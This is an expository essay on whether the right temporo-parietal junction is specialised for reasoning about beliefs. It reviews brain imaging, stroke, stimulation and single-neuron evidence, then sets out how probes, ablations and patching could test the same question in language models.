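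Both sides of the dispute were therefore partly right. One area responds to beliefs but not to arrows, as Saxe argued, and an area within the RTPJ responds to both, as Mitchell argued. Both areas respond more to beliefs than to photographs, so the usual localiser could pick out some of each.

The general component is still sensitive to content. If it did a job that both kinds of story needed equally, it should respond to them equally, but its signal was lower for photograph stories. Difficulty doesn't obviously explain the difference, since people answered both kinds of question about equally fast. The belief component peaked 11 seconds after a story began, and the general component peaked at 17 or 18 seconds. The question appeared at 10 seconds and the blood response lags by several seconds, so the general component may have responded mainly to the question.

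The number of tasks assigned to a component also depends on the threshold. A component on the left responded more to remembered words than to new ones, but its response to remembered words alone (p = 0.026) fell just short of the threshold, so Igelström and colleagues did not count it. They also had to match components across different groups of people by position and connections. The general component appeared further back in the oddball task than in the others, so the five tasks may have used neighbouring patches of tissue rather than a single area.

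### What a general process would have to do

To test the claim that the RTPJ runs a general process, researchers have to specify the process. In the best-known proposal, the RTPJ reorients attention. One network, which includes the frontal eye fields, keeps attention on the current goal, and the RTPJ interrupts that network when something unexpected but relevant appears. In the story about Jenny's chocolate, the reader would have to shift attention from the fridge, where the chocolate is, back to the cupboard.

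If this is right, the RTPJ should act before the network it interrupts. Geng and Vossel (2013), in *Re-evaluating the role of TPJ in attentional control*, argue that it probably acts later. The frontal eye fields respond between 50 and 138 milliseconds after a stimulus. Magnetic pulses that briefly disrupt the temporo-parietal junction mostly affect performance when delivered 150 to 250 milliseconds after the stimulus, although one experiment also found an effect at 90 to 120 milliseconds.

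Geng and Vossel propose instead that the temporo-parietal junction does contextual updating, which means it revises a person's internal model of the current situation when new information arrives. The revised model then guides what the person does and expects next. They predict the most activity for events that the person must respond to in the task and for events that violate expectations. A correctly cued target should therefore activate the region, but less than a miscued one. In a false-belief story, readers have to revise their model of the object's location to match where it was when the character left.

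But a photograph story requires the same revision, to match the moment when someone took the picture. Contextual updating therefore explains why both kinds of story might activate the region, but not why belief stories activate it more. To explain that, it would need an extra assumption, such as that readers keep checking whether Jenny has learned anything new but know that a photograph will stay the same. Brain maps alone are also unlikely to refute the theory, because Geng and Vossel accept that the region may contain several specialised parts and suggest that these parts do similar computations on different material.

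Perner's account, in which the region handles conflicting perspectives, explains the difference between the two kinds of story, but his group's experiment with false signs supported it only on the left side of the brain.

In Carter and Huettel's nexus model, the temporo-parietal junction takes general inputs and produces a specialised output. They propose that the brain's processing streams for attention, memory, language and the perception of people meet there and combine to create a "social context", which they define as a decision situation involving another agent whose goals or actions can influence one's own behaviour. If they are right, the region should become active when a situation turns social and disengage when the other agent stops mattering, even if the agent is still present.

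Their best evidence comes from a simplified poker game. Activity patterns in the temporo-parietal junction predicted whether people would bluff against a human opponent, but not against a computer. This difference disappeared in players who thought the computer was the better opponent.

Jenny doesn't fit the definition, because nothing she does can affect the reader, yet stories like hers activate the region strongly. Carter and Huettel accept that people can use the same processes when no real social situation exists, as when they watch moving shapes that seem to act out a story. Fiction could be another such case, but allowing such cases makes the theory much harder to refute. The results of Igelström and colleagues also fit the theory poorly, because the area where all five tasks converged was not the area most specific to beliefs.

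Thinking about attention may also matter. In *Temporo-parietal cortex involved in modeling one's own and others' attention*, Guterstam, Bio and colleagues (2021) had people read stories in which someone either chose to attend to an object or had their attention caught by it. Activity patterns in the left temporo-parietal junction distinguished the two. Tracking what someone has noticed helps people work out what that person believes, so brain areas for attention and belief could overlap even if readers never shifted their own attention. However, this evidence is again from the left side, and the dispute is mostly about the right.

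### Six kinds of task

Schurz and Perner (2015), in *An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind*, tested nine theories against a meta-analysis of six kinds of task, each with its own control:

- **Belief stories:** false beliefs compared with false photographs.
- **Traits:** judging whether a word such as "nervous" could describe a person, compared with judging whether a word could describe an object.
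- **Games:** playing against a person, compared with playing against a computer.
- **Shapes:** watching triangles that seem to interact, compared with triangles that move at random.
- **Eyes:** choosing a word for someone's mental state from a photograph of their eyes, compared with identifying their sex.
- **Rational actions:** predicting what a person will do, such as a prisoner who has broken the bars of his window and walked to his bed, compared with predicting a physical event.

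For each theory of the temporo-parietal junction, Schurz and Perner worked out which tasks should activate the region more than the controls do. The back part of the right temporo-parietal junction was active for all six tasks. The table shows the main theories and leaves out a task where Schurz and Perner could not derive a clear prediction.

| Proposed function | Should be active | Should not be active | Wrong about |
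|---|---|---|---|
| Representing thoughts and beliefs (Saxe) | Belief stories, games; with extra assumptions, traits, shapes and rational actions | Eyes | Eyes |
| Inferring passing states such as goals | Belief stories, games, shapes, eyes, rational actions | Traits | Traits |
| Predicting external events | Belief stories, games, shapes | Eyes, rational actions | Eyes, rational actions |
| Reorienting attention | Games | The other five | The other five |
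| Handling different perspectives | Belief stories, traits | Shapes, eyes, rational actions | None |

The reorienting theory did worst. Its most damaging failure is on the belief stories. Readers must turn away from what they know about the present in both the belief and photograph stories, so if the RTPJ only reoriented attention, subtracting the photograph condition from the belief condition should leave little or no activity there. Some of the other predictions are easier to dispute. For example, Schurz and Perner assume that nothing in the triangle films captures attention, but a triangle that suddenly changes course might.

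Saxe's theory failed on the eyes task. Schurz and Perner reasoned that a viewer can see that someone looks concerned without working out what the concern is about, so the task should not involve thoughts in Saxe's sense. She could reply that viewers wonder what the concern is about anyway.

The perspective account made no wrong predictions, but there are reasons to discount its score. Perner was judging his own theory, and its prediction about traits was tentative. That prediction rests on the idea that many traits involve an unusual point of view. In an example from *Systematic Comparison of Brain Imaging Meta-Analyses of ToM with vPT*, a man who persists with his point in a meeting is stubborn if he rates his arguments more highly than other people do.

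Schurz and Perner also tested this account in the inferior parietal lobule, which they treat as the upper part of the temporo-parietal junction. Only the belief-story and trait tasks activated it. The area further back responded to all six tasks, so any theory that predicted no activity for one of them was wrong there. This scoring favours theories that predict activity for every task, and they note that the most accurate theories were often the least specific about the process. They did not score contextual updating or the nexus model.

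### Language and theory of mind in individual brains

Reading a belief story also requires language, and pooled brain maps for theory-of-mind tasks overlap with those for tasks about meaning. *The Role of the Right Language Network and the Multiple‐Demand Network* offers two explanations. Reasoning about minds may depend on general processing of meaning, or the sentences and stories in the language experiments may have made people think about minds.

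Researchers can examine this better by studying each person's brain separately, as two recent projects did. Neither compared beliefs with a cueing task, so they provide evidence about the role of language but not about the dispute over attention. *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* located the networks in each of 43 people and measured how closely activity followed different material. Activity in the theory-of-mind network followed both spoken stories and silent films about people's thoughts, but followed an explanatory text only weakly. Activity in the language network followed spoken material more closely than silent films.

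Shain, Paunov and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence of theory of mind reasoning in the human language network*, studied 151 people. All the core language regions responded more to false-belief stories than to the control stories, but Shain and colleagues traced most of the difference to the language of the stories, and found no such effect in a theory-of-mind task without words. They conclude that language processing and theory of mind do not overlap in the brain. A localiser that uses the same stories in a language model could likewise pick out units that respond to the language of the stories rather than to beliefs.

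## Brain damage, brain stimulation and single-neuron recordings

A scan can show that a region is active during a task, but not that the task depends on it. The region might only be receiving the result of a computation done elsewhere. Or, as Kubit and Jack suggested for the cueing task, its activity might rise only because another network has stopped suppressing it. Subtracting one condition from another can also hide a region that matters. If understanding belief stories and understanding photograph stories depend equally on the same region, the subtraction won't show it.

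To learn whether a task depends on a brain region, researchers have to see what happens when that region stops working normally. Strokes provide such cases, but the damage doesn't follow functional borders, and the brain may reorganise in the years before anyone tests the patient. Magnetic stimulation briefly disrupts a patch of healthy cortex, so researchers can compare the same person with and without the disruption. Electrodes inside the brain can record single neurons, which a scanner cannot, but recording doesn't disrupt the region.

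On Saxe's view, as Koster-Hale and Saxe explain in *Functional neuroimaging of theory of mind*, scrambling the activity of the theory-of-mind regions should make all minds seem alike, as if everyone had the same beliefs and desires. More severe damage might remove the ability to reason about other people's minds entirely, while leaving other kinds of thinking much less affected. If belief reasoning instead reuses a general process, the same damage should also impair some task unrelated to minds.

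### Three patients with strokes on the left

In *The left temporo-parietal junction is necessary for representing someone else's belief*, Samson, Apperly and colleagues (2004) tested three people, known as PF, DB and RH, whose strokes had damaged the left temporo-parietal junction six to eight years earlier. The patients read 12 stories, each with four questions. In one story, Zack puts the milk in the fridge and leaves. Kim then has cereal, finishes the milk and throws the carton in the bin. The questions were where Zack thinks the carton is, where it would be if Kim had not had cereal, where it was at the beginning and where it is now.

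None of the three patients scored above chance on the belief questions. Each question had two possible answers, so a patient had to get at least 10 of the 12 right to score above chance. Someone guessing would do that only 1.9% of the time. DB and RH have aphasia, a language impairment, and also made mistakes on the control questions, so their results on the stories are hard to interpret.

PF's results are more informative. "In the fridge" is the right answer to three of the four questions. PF could easily say where the carton was at the beginning, and she made no errors about where it would be if Kim had not had cereal, but she couldn't reliably say where Zack thought it was. She could therefore recall the earlier location and imagine a different course of events. This counts against the simplest version of reuse, in which belief reasoning is just looking up where something used to be.

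Samson and colleagues also used silent videos. A woman watches a man put a green object in one of two identical boxes, but the viewer can't see which. She leaves, the man swaps the boxes, and she comes back and points to the wrong one. To find the object, the viewer has to realise that she is mistaken and choose the other box. In an ordinary false-belief task, people can go wrong because they fail to set aside what they know about the object's location, but here the viewer doesn't already know the location.

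Again, none of the three beat chance, but they made no mistakes on two kinds of control video. In one, the woman points before the man swaps the boxes, so viewers have to update the object's location but don't have to work out that she is wrong. In the other, the man moves the object in plain sight, and viewers have to ignore the woman's misleading clue.

### The same patients and a photograph

*Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients* (Apperly, Samson and colleagues, 2007) then replaced the woman's belief with a photograph and tested 11 people, including PF, DB and RH. In the new videos, a woman takes a Polaroid of the open boxes and lays it face down. A man swaps the boxes and then turns the photograph over. The viewer has to realise that the photograph now shows the object on the wrong side.

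In this design, the viewer has to use the photograph as a clue to the present, and it misleads them. This answers Perner's objection that an old photograph isn't false. Apperly and colleagues had another reason to replace the usual photograph task. Children with autism often do better on that task than on false-belief tasks, but in a 1999 experiment the advantage had disappeared when the scene was photographed empty and the object was added afterwards. The advantage may have come from how easily the children could bring the photographed object to mind.

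Each task had 12 key trials. Seven patients failed to beat chance on either task, and the other four beat chance on both.

| Patient | Main damage | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DB | Left angular gyrus, superior and middle temporal gyri | Failed |
| PF | Left angular and supramarginal gyri, superior temporal gyrus | Failed |
| RH | Left angular and supramarginal gyri, superior temporal gyrus | Failed |
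| DS | Left frontal lobe | Failed |
| FK | Frontal, temporal and occipital areas on both sides | Failed |
| GA | Both temporal lobes, extending into the left frontal lobe | Failed |
| PW | Right inferior and middle frontal gyri, superior temporal gyrus | Failed |
| WBA | Right inferior and middle frontal gyri, superior temporal gyrus | Passed |
| CN | Both medial temporal lobes | Passed |
| MH | Left angular and supramarginal gyri, lentiform nucleus | Passed |
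| PH | Left temporal and frontal lobes | Passed |

If performance on the two tasks were unrelated, the same seven people would fail both only once in 330 times. The patients took the photograph task 10 to 14 months after the belief task, so a bad day or a single confusing session can't explain the match. DB, PF and RH also did well on the photograph task's control videos. DB made one error on the memory controls, and PF and RH made two each. The other four who failed are less informative because they all made errors on the belief task's controls, and FK and DS were at chance on its memory controls.

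According to Saxe, PH's stroke left him unable to use grammar to understand sentences such as "Mary was pushed by Bob", but in nonverbal tests he can still work out what one person thinks another person thinks. Adults who have already learned to reason about beliefs can apparently do so without intact grammar, which fits the separation between language and belief reasoning that Shain and colleagues found in healthy brains.

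### Why the two abilities might fail together

Reuse is a natural explanation: the belief and photograph tasks need the same process, and the damage removed it. That process isn't memory for earlier locations or the ability to imagine an alternative, because both were intact in PF. It might be the ability to understand that one thing can represent another, sometimes wrongly. Apperly and colleagues point out that this process could still be specialised for representations in general. It might even have developed for beliefs first and later been used for photographs too.

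They also considered two separate deficits, one in belief reasoning and one in a general process that relies on neighbouring tissue, but thought a single deficit more plausible because it is simpler. Simplicity is a weak argument with three patients whose injuries overlap heavily. Neighbouring patches of cortex often share a blood supply, so one stroke can easily damage two of them.

Another demand that the two key tasks share, apart from representation, could also be responsible. Both require the viewer to update a location after a swap and then reinterpret a clue. On a separate test of updating working memory, PF scored 33% and DB 50%, while people without brain damage scored between 67% and 100%. Weak memory can't be the whole explanation, because the control videos also require updating, and some patients who passed the belief task were impaired on independent tests of memory, inhibition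 or language. But weak memory may still contribute when combined with the harder inference.

The pass mark of 10 out of 12 also obscures how severe a failure is. A patient who answers correctly three-quarters of the time would reach it in only 39% of attempts, so a patient who fails both tasks could have a mild problem with photographs and a severe one with beliefs. Patients could also pass without reasoning about representation. The rule "if the man swapped the boxes, choose the side opposite the clue" gives the right answer on the false-belief, false-photograph and memory-control trials. PF, DB and RH evidently didn't use it, because they failed trials that it would have answered correctly, but the patients who passed might have.

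Evidence from children suggests the opposite. Apperly and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Virginia Slaughter in which young children's scores on belief and photograph tasks did not correlate, and training on one task did not improve scores on the other. They suspect that the older photograph task was a poor match for the belief task. Alternatively, children may start with separate abilities that later come to rely on one process.

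The patients are also weaker evidence that the left temporo-parietal junction is the crucial location than the title of Samson and colleagues' paper implies. MH has damage to the same two folds of that region as PF and RH, but passed both tasks. PF, DB and RH all have damage to the superior temporal gyrus, just below, which the description of MH's injury does not mention. The important tissue might be in that gyrus, or MH's damage might be less complete. These descriptions can settle little, because PW and WBA have identical listed damage, yet PW failed both tasks and WBA passed both.

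Saxe accepts the shared failure, which fits her view of the left side. Her claim about beliefs concerns the right temporo-parietal junction, which was not the main site of damage in any of the 11 patients. Strokes there often impair people's ability to reorient attention and can leave them unaware of the left half of space. If the belief and attention regions are about a centimetre apart, as Scholz and colleagues found, most strokes will damage both, so we could not infer from a patient with both impairments whether the two abilities share neurons.

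### Magnetic pulses and moral judgement

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses a coil against the scalp to induce a current in the cortex beneath it, so researchers can test the right side in healthy people. In *Prefrontal and Temporo-Parietal Involvement in Taking Others' Perspective* (2008), Costa, Torriero and colleagues gave 11 people false-belief stories after real or sham stimulation. Stimulating either the right temporo-parietal area or the right prefrontal cortex interfered with their performance. The RTPJ may therefore be one of several regions needed for the task, as Saxe would expect.

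The best-known experiments measured moral judgement instead. Suppose Grace puts sugar in a friend's coffee, believing it is poison. Most people condemn her because of what she believed. In *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation* (2010), Young, Camprodon and colleagues stimulated the RTPJ before people judged such stories and, in a second experiment, while they were judging them. In both experiments, people relied less on the character's mental state, judging attempted harms more permissible than they did when a control site was stimulated. Live Science's *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation* quotes Young as saying that people also judged accidental harms more harshly, as one would expect if they gave more weight to outcomes and less to beliefs.

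Distraction from the pulses is unlikely to explain the effect. When the researchers stimulated a nearby site, judgements were almost the same as with no stimulation, according to MIT News. Saxe, a co-author, told the same outlet that stimulation biases moral judgements but does not reverse them. So the RTPJ seems to help people use beliefs, but they can still judge an action when the region is disrupted.

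The experiments were small, with eight people in one and 12 in the other, who rated actions from 1 (absolutely forbidden) to 7 (absolutely permissible). Even when researchers compare each person with themselves, a study of eight people has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average change is about 1.2 times its standard deviation across people. Small studies that find an effect therefore tend to overestimate it. Later results have varied. Leloup, Miletich and colleagues (2016) note in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction* that stimulation has sometimes mainly affected judgements of attempted harm and sometimes judgements of accidents. They suggest that the RTPJ may contribute to moral judgement in more than one way.

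A change in moral judgement also doesn't show that people stopped representing the belief. Saxe describes two peaks of RTPJ activity in moral stories, one when readers learn what a character believes and another when they use that belief to judge the action. In the second experiment, the pulses came as people made their judgement, after they had read about the belief, so they may have known what Grace thought but given it less weight. The moral stories also had no non-mental control, such as a misleading photograph, so the result supports a causal role for the RTPJ but doesn't show that this role is specific to reasoning about minds.

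### Stimulation that affects attention and belief

Krall, Volz and colleagues (2016), in *The Right Temporoparietal Junction in Attention and Social Interaction*, tested both attention and belief reasoning in one experiment. They stimulated the front part of the RTPJ, where their earlier meta-analysis had found overlapping activity for cueing and false-belief tasks. People became worse at reorienting attention and made more errors on false-belief trials. Those whose attention worsened more also tended to have a larger increase in false-belief errors.

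This is better evidence for a shared process than overlapping scans, because it shows that both tasks depend on something near the coil. But the coil sits closer to its target in some people, and some people's brains react more strongly to the same pulse. These people would show larger effects on both tasks even if the tasks relied on separate groups of neurons, which could also explain the correlation. TMS affects at least a centimetre or so of cortex, so it can't reliably disrupt one of two neighbouring regions without affecting the other.

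We can't tell from the sizes of these effects whether stimulating the RTPJ harms belief reasoning more than attention. Young and colleagues measured shifts in moral ratings on a seven-point scale, whereas Krall and colleagues measured performance on a cueing task and errors about beliefs. A large change in one measure and a small change in another may reflect how sensitive the tests are. A fair comparison would need tasks of equal difficulty and reliability, given to the same people with the coil in the same place.

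In *Contextual Updating in Attentional Orienting Relies on the Right Temporoparietal Junction* (2026), Parisi, Mazzi and colleagues used a cueing task designed to separate reorienting from contextual updating. They linked the RTPJ to updating, as Geng and Vossel had proposed. Under either account of attention, the RTPJ or a close neighbour has a causal role in a task that doesn't involve reasoning about anyone's mental states.

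TMS can also show which regions communicate. *Rapid rTPJ-driven cortical interactions encode malicious intentions* recorded the brain's electrical response to TMS pulses while people viewed harmful acts. Between about 20 and 65 milliseconds after a pulse to the RTPJ, the response over the front of the brain was larger for intentional than for accidental harm. Pulses to the left temporo-parietal junction did not produce this difference. The researchers traced the response to the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex. This fits Mitchell's suggestion that the RTPJ's function might depend on which regions it interacts with, though it doesn't show what that function is.

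### Cells that track another person's belief

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which lets researchers record single neurons there. In *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans* (2021), Mohsen Jamali, Ziv Williams and colleagues recorded such neurons while patients followed short stories and answered questions about them. Some neurons carried information about whether another person's belief was true or false, and some carried information about what the person believed. The neurons also distinguished another person's beliefs from the patient's own. Researchers have since compared language models with these recordings.

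The stories varied widely, so a single familiar object or phrase is unlikely to explain the responses. But a neuron that responds differently to true and false beliefs could be tracking the belief or any mismatch between a representation and the world. A neuron specialised for beliefs should stop making this distinction when the story features an outdated photograph instead of a mistaken person. Even then, recording shows only that the information is present. To show that belief reasoning needs these neurons, researchers would have to silence them while leaving their neighbours active, which they cannot yet do in people. The recordings also come from a prefrontal region, so they can't establish what the RTPJ does.

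Single-neuron recordings do show that neurons within one region can carry different information. Groups of neurons with separate functions may therefore be mixed together, not just side by side as Scholz and colleagues proposed. Koster-Hale and Saxe note that in the primary visual cortex, neurons that respond to colour sit among others that respond to the orientation of lines. Suppose a tenth of the neurons in the RTPJ respond only to beliefs and another tenth only to misleading arrows, with the two groups evenly mixed. Every voxel would respond to both tasks, even if researchers used smaller voxels. A stroke or a magnetic pulse would impair both abilities, although no neuron took part in both.

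Koster-Hale and Saxe also raise the possibility of a continuous map in the cortex, with one end directing attention to unexpected places and the other to unexpected people, actions or thoughts. If so, activity should move gradually along the cortex as an event becomes more social. On this view, as on Geng and Vossel's, a difference in the location of activity would not by itself show a difference in process.

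### What remains undecided

The causal evidence from people shows that belief reasoning involves more than remembering where things used to be, and makes it likely that the RTPJ contributes to how people use beliefs. Whether the RTPJ is needed more for beliefs than for misleading photographs is still unknown, because none of these studies disrupted it during matched belief and photograph tasks. Researchers could do this by showing Apperly and colleagues' two sets of videos to healthy people while stimulating the RTPJ. If people got worse only at the belief videos, that would be strong evidence that the RTPJ is specialised for beliefs. If they got worse at both, the cause could be one shared process or two sets of neurons that the stimulation affects together.

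## What each account predicts for language models

Saxe and Mitchell disagree about a region of cortex. Transformers have no cortex, so to test either position on a language model, researchers have to restate it as a claim about the parts of the model that produce the word "cupboard" in response to the story about Jenny.

Some of those parts are bound to be general. Every question passes through components that process the words and produce the answer, so even researchers who strongly favour specialisation shouldn't expect a circuit that shares nothing with the rest of the model. The disagreement is about the steps in between. The model has to store where the chocolate was when Jenny left, select her view over the current state of the world, and retrieve the corresponding location.

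Under specialisation, these steps have their own parts, while under full reuse they share parts with the matching photograph question. A mixed arrangement is also possible, in which general parts store and fetch locations but beliefs have their own selection step. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses the term "value slot" for the part that holds the content, such as "cupboard", and "router" for the part that selects whose content the model reads out. A router that worked only for beliefs would fit the mixed account, while one that also worked for photographs would be a case of reuse.

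| Account | Probe | Ablation | Patch from a photograph story | Order of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | A probe trained on beliefs fails on photographs | Removing certain parts harms belief answers and largely spares photograph answers | Neither the photographed location nor the selection signal works in a belief story | Belief answers can improve on their own, as their parts form |
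| Full reuse | A probe trained on either one works on the other | Any removal that harms one harms the other about as much | Both the location and the selection signal work | Both kinds of answer improve together |
| Shared parts with a belief-specific selection step | A probe for the stored location transfers, but a probe for whose view to read does not | Removing storage or fetching harms both, and removing the selector harms only belief answers | The location works, but the selection signal does not | Storage and fetching form first, and belief answers improve later, when the selector forms |

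Suppose a photograph in one story shows the chocolate in the drawer. In another story, Jenny believes the chocolate is in the cupboard, but it is really in the fridge. In a patching test, a researcher copies the activation that holds the photographed location over the one that holds the location Jenny believes. If the model then says that Jenny will look in the drawer, it can use a location stored for a photograph to answer a question about belief.

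To test the selector, the researcher asks the model where Jenny's chocolate really is and copies in the activation from the end of a question about what a photograph shows. If the answer changes from "fridge" to "cupboard", where Jenny thinks the chocolate is, the signal for reading a photograph can also direct the model to Jenny's belief.

The order of learning is harder to study, because researchers need copies of the model saved throughout training. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), attention heads start out interchangeable and can take on distinct functions abruptly. Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time, form during a short period of training, when the model also gets much better at learning from examples in its prompt. A selector for beliefs might appear just as suddenly.

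Timing alone is weak evidence, but researchers can also interfere with training. In models that learn by filling in blanks, suppressing an attention pattern that tracks grammar delayed the ability that normally develops after it. If suppressing a candidate selector delayed learning to answer questions about beliefs but not questions about photographs, that would be good evidence that the selector is specific to beliefs.

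### Results that fit more than one account

A probe that finds where Jenny thinks the chocolate is fits all three accounts, because each requires the model to represent that location. Even a probe that transfers from photographs to beliefs may only be detecting the answer, because the residual stream represents "cupboard" just before the model writes the word, regardless of how the model computed the answer.

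The shared answer also makes results from other tools harder to interpret. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found signs that heads selected on a symbolic task also mattered for a task in ordinary language. But both tasks ended in "yes" or "no", so the heads may help produce the answer rather than weigh the evidence.

If ablating a component harms belief and photograph answers alike, the component might do a middle step for both, as the mixed account and full reuse predict. It might also just help to write the answer, which is compatible with specialisation. An ablation that harms only belief answers counts against full reuse, provided the belief questions weren't harder to begin with. To distinguish specialisation from the mixed account, researchers would also have to find the parts that store and fetch Jenny's location and check whether the photograph question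 needs them.

Counting shared parts is less informative than it looks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) examined 136 pairs of variants of the same task. For each variant, it found a circuit, which is a set of components and connections that accounts for the model's behaviour. It then tested whether that circuit also accounted for behaviour on the other variant.

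The median overlap between two circuits' most important connections was 0.54 when both circuits worked for each other's variants and 0.45 when neither did, where 1 would mean identical sets. So two circuits can share much of their structure and still not work for each other's variants. In some pairs, only one circuit worked for the other variant, which could mean that one mechanism contains the other or that two different mechanisms partly overlap. Even a shared head may do different things in each circuit, since *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that one head can produce different outputs in different tasks.

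Component size also affects how much overlap researchers find between tasks, as voxel size did in the scans. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found 17 components in a small Llama model that belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were whole MLP blocks, the part of each layer that transforms each token's vector separately. A block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share a block while using different neurons in it.

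Individual neurons were much more specific to one task, but few recurred even across examples of the same task. Researchers can therefore miss specialisation when they search among blocks and overestimate it when they search among neurons.

Two tasks can rely on some of the same neurons before a model has learned anything. Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, trained a model with 410 million parameters from scratch and estimated at every step which neurons mattered most for each of 14 tasks. While the weights were still random, two closely related grammar tasks shared 15% of their top neurons, compared with 1% expected by chance. A random network has no learned mechanism for the tasks to share, so the overlap must come from how similar inputs pass through it. Belief and photograph stories are also very similar, so researchers who compare them should repeat the comparison on an untrained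 copy of the model.

### A text model's counterpart to reorienting attention

In Mitchell's experiment, the alternative to belief reasoning was shifting attention from the expected box to the other one. Attention in language models is a different process. Attention heads copy information at every token, whether or not anything unexpected has happened, so the model has no steady focus for a surprise to interrupt. For language models, the alternative must be some other task that they already perform and whose circuitry they could reuse to process stories about beliefs.

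One candidate is entity tracking, which means keeping track of where things are as they move in a text. In a typical test, the model reads what several boxes contain and how a few items are moved, then has to say what is in one box now. The answer depends only on the box's current contents, not on what anyone believes is in it.

Noticing that a record is out of date requires more. When a bus company changes its departure times, a reader has to learn the new time and also remember that the printed timetable shows the old one. Photograph stories test the same ability. This ability is the closest of the candidates to Geng and Vossel's contextual updating, in which people revise their model of a situation when they get new information.

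The model may also just have to choose between conflicting values, such as the cupboard and the fridge in the story about Jenny, either of which could plausibly come next. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) provides a good example of general machinery for such choices. It compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an early and small language model. In one task, Matthew and Robert are at school, Robert gives someone a ring, and the model has to supply "Matthew". In the other, the model is given a list of three coloured objects and has to name the colour of one.

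Both tasks begin with heads that detect a repeated word and end with "mover" heads that copy one of the options into the answer. The model uses 32 heads across the two tasks, and 25 of them serve both. The main difference is in which heads steer the movers. In the names task, a few heads steer them away from Robert, while in the colours task, other heads steer them towards the right object. The steering heads from the names task are also active in the colours task, but their signal there is noisy and doesn't help. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to act as they do in the names task, accuracy on the colours task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

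That is close to the mixed account, with general copying and more specific steering. Such overlap isn't inevitable, because the circuit another group found for judging which number is greater had essentially no overlap with the one for names.

The attention heads that settle conflicts between a memorised fact and a contrary statement in the prompt may also be specific to one subject area. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), which studies these conflicts, notes that some heads from earlier work dealt mainly with geography.

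Testing Saxe's account against conflict is complicated because she already assigns the choice between "cupboard" and "fridge" to regions outside the RTPJ. If a model used the same heads for this choice in both kinds of story, she could accept that result and still expect separate machinery for representing what Jenny thinks.

The comparison task determines what a test for belief-tracking circuitry can show. Suppose that removing a certain attention head makes a model fail questions about where Jenny thinks the chocolate is and what the photograph shows, but not questions about which box contains the key. Researchers who compared beliefs only with boxes would call the head specialised for beliefs, while researchers who compared them with photographs would call it reused, even if both groups' measurements were accurate.

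In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether theory of mind shares machinery with pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. If it does, removing the units that respond most to theory-of-mind stories should harm both abilities more than removing the same number of the least responsive units, while leaving basic language skills intact.

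They call this sharing functional integration and contrast it with functional specialisation. But people usually have to think about the speaker's mind to understand irony, so a model with circuitry used only for reasoning about minds could satisfy every one of these predictions. Integration in this sense is therefore compatible with specialisation for mental states. The entity-tracking tests that Tsvilodub and colleagues added are more relevant to the dispute over the RTPJ.

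### Whether the brain evidence should carry over

A disputed finding about brains can shift expectations about models only a little. Suppose someone is 60% confident that the RTPJ is specialised for beliefs, and thinks there is a 60% chance that a model's solution matches the brain's, whether or not the brain's is specialised. The chance that the model is specialised is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, so someone who started at 50% would barely change their estimate. Even if both figures were 80%, the chance would be only 68%. These figures are illustrative, but realistic ones are unlikely to give a much stronger conclusion.

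There is reason to doubt that brains and transformers track beliefs in the same way. In the brain, long connections take up space and energy, so neurons that work together benefit from being close together. A transformer's components all read from and write to the same residual stream, so it gains nothing by keeping the parts for one job close together.

Evolution may also have prepared the human brain for reasoning about minds, whereas a model starts from random weights. Tsvilodub and colleagues note more generally that a model's architecture doesn't force it to solve problems the way humans do.

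Models can also represent more features than they have units, by giving each feature a direction that involves many units. One unit might then contribute both to tracking beliefs and to something unrelated, such as representing French verbs. Beliefs could still have their own subspace, but examining individual units would be a poor way to find it.

Training on text alone could also make a difference. Infants have to work out what people know partly from where those people look, but a writer can state that Jenny didn't see the move. Writers also mention people's thoughts far more often than they mention outdated photographs. A model might therefore learn to look up old locations for beliefs first and later use the same process for photographs. That would still be reuse, even though the process had developed for beliefs. Apperly and colleagues suggested a similar history for humans.

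The best argument for expecting dedicated circuitry is that similar problems can lead to similar solutions. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, compare this to the separate evolution of wings in birds and bats. Perhaps any system that predicts what people do has to keep their beliefs separate from the facts, and dedicated circuitry is the best way to do that.

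But this argument favours whichever solution works best, and we don't know which one does. Tsvilodub and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue for shared mechanisms, because a model can compress what it learns by using one mechanism for several tasks. So the brain is at most a hint about what works, and it is hard to interpret while neuroscientists still disagree about the RTPJ.

### When trained networks specialise

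Experiments on artificial networks are a better guide, because researchers can choose the tasks and see what structure forms. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process their input one moment at a time, on 20 simple tasks. One task was to remember a direction and respond in that direction after a delay, and another was to respond in the opposite direction. The units formed clusters, and removing a cluster impaired the tasks that shared a particular process, such as reversing the direction, but left others intact.

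Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, found that in networks trained on 15 tasks, those that required remembering a direction used the same ring of stable states, with a point on the ring for each direction. A few tasks with unusual demands used separate machinery. Networks almost ten times larger still shared machinery across tasks, even without noise, so limited capacity doesn't explain the sharing.

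Driscoll and colleagues also found clusters in networks whose units could be negative as well as positive, but these clusters didn't line up with individual units. The 2019 method searches unit by unit, so it missed them. Values in a transformer's residual stream can also be negative, so a unit-by-unit search might miss clusters there too.

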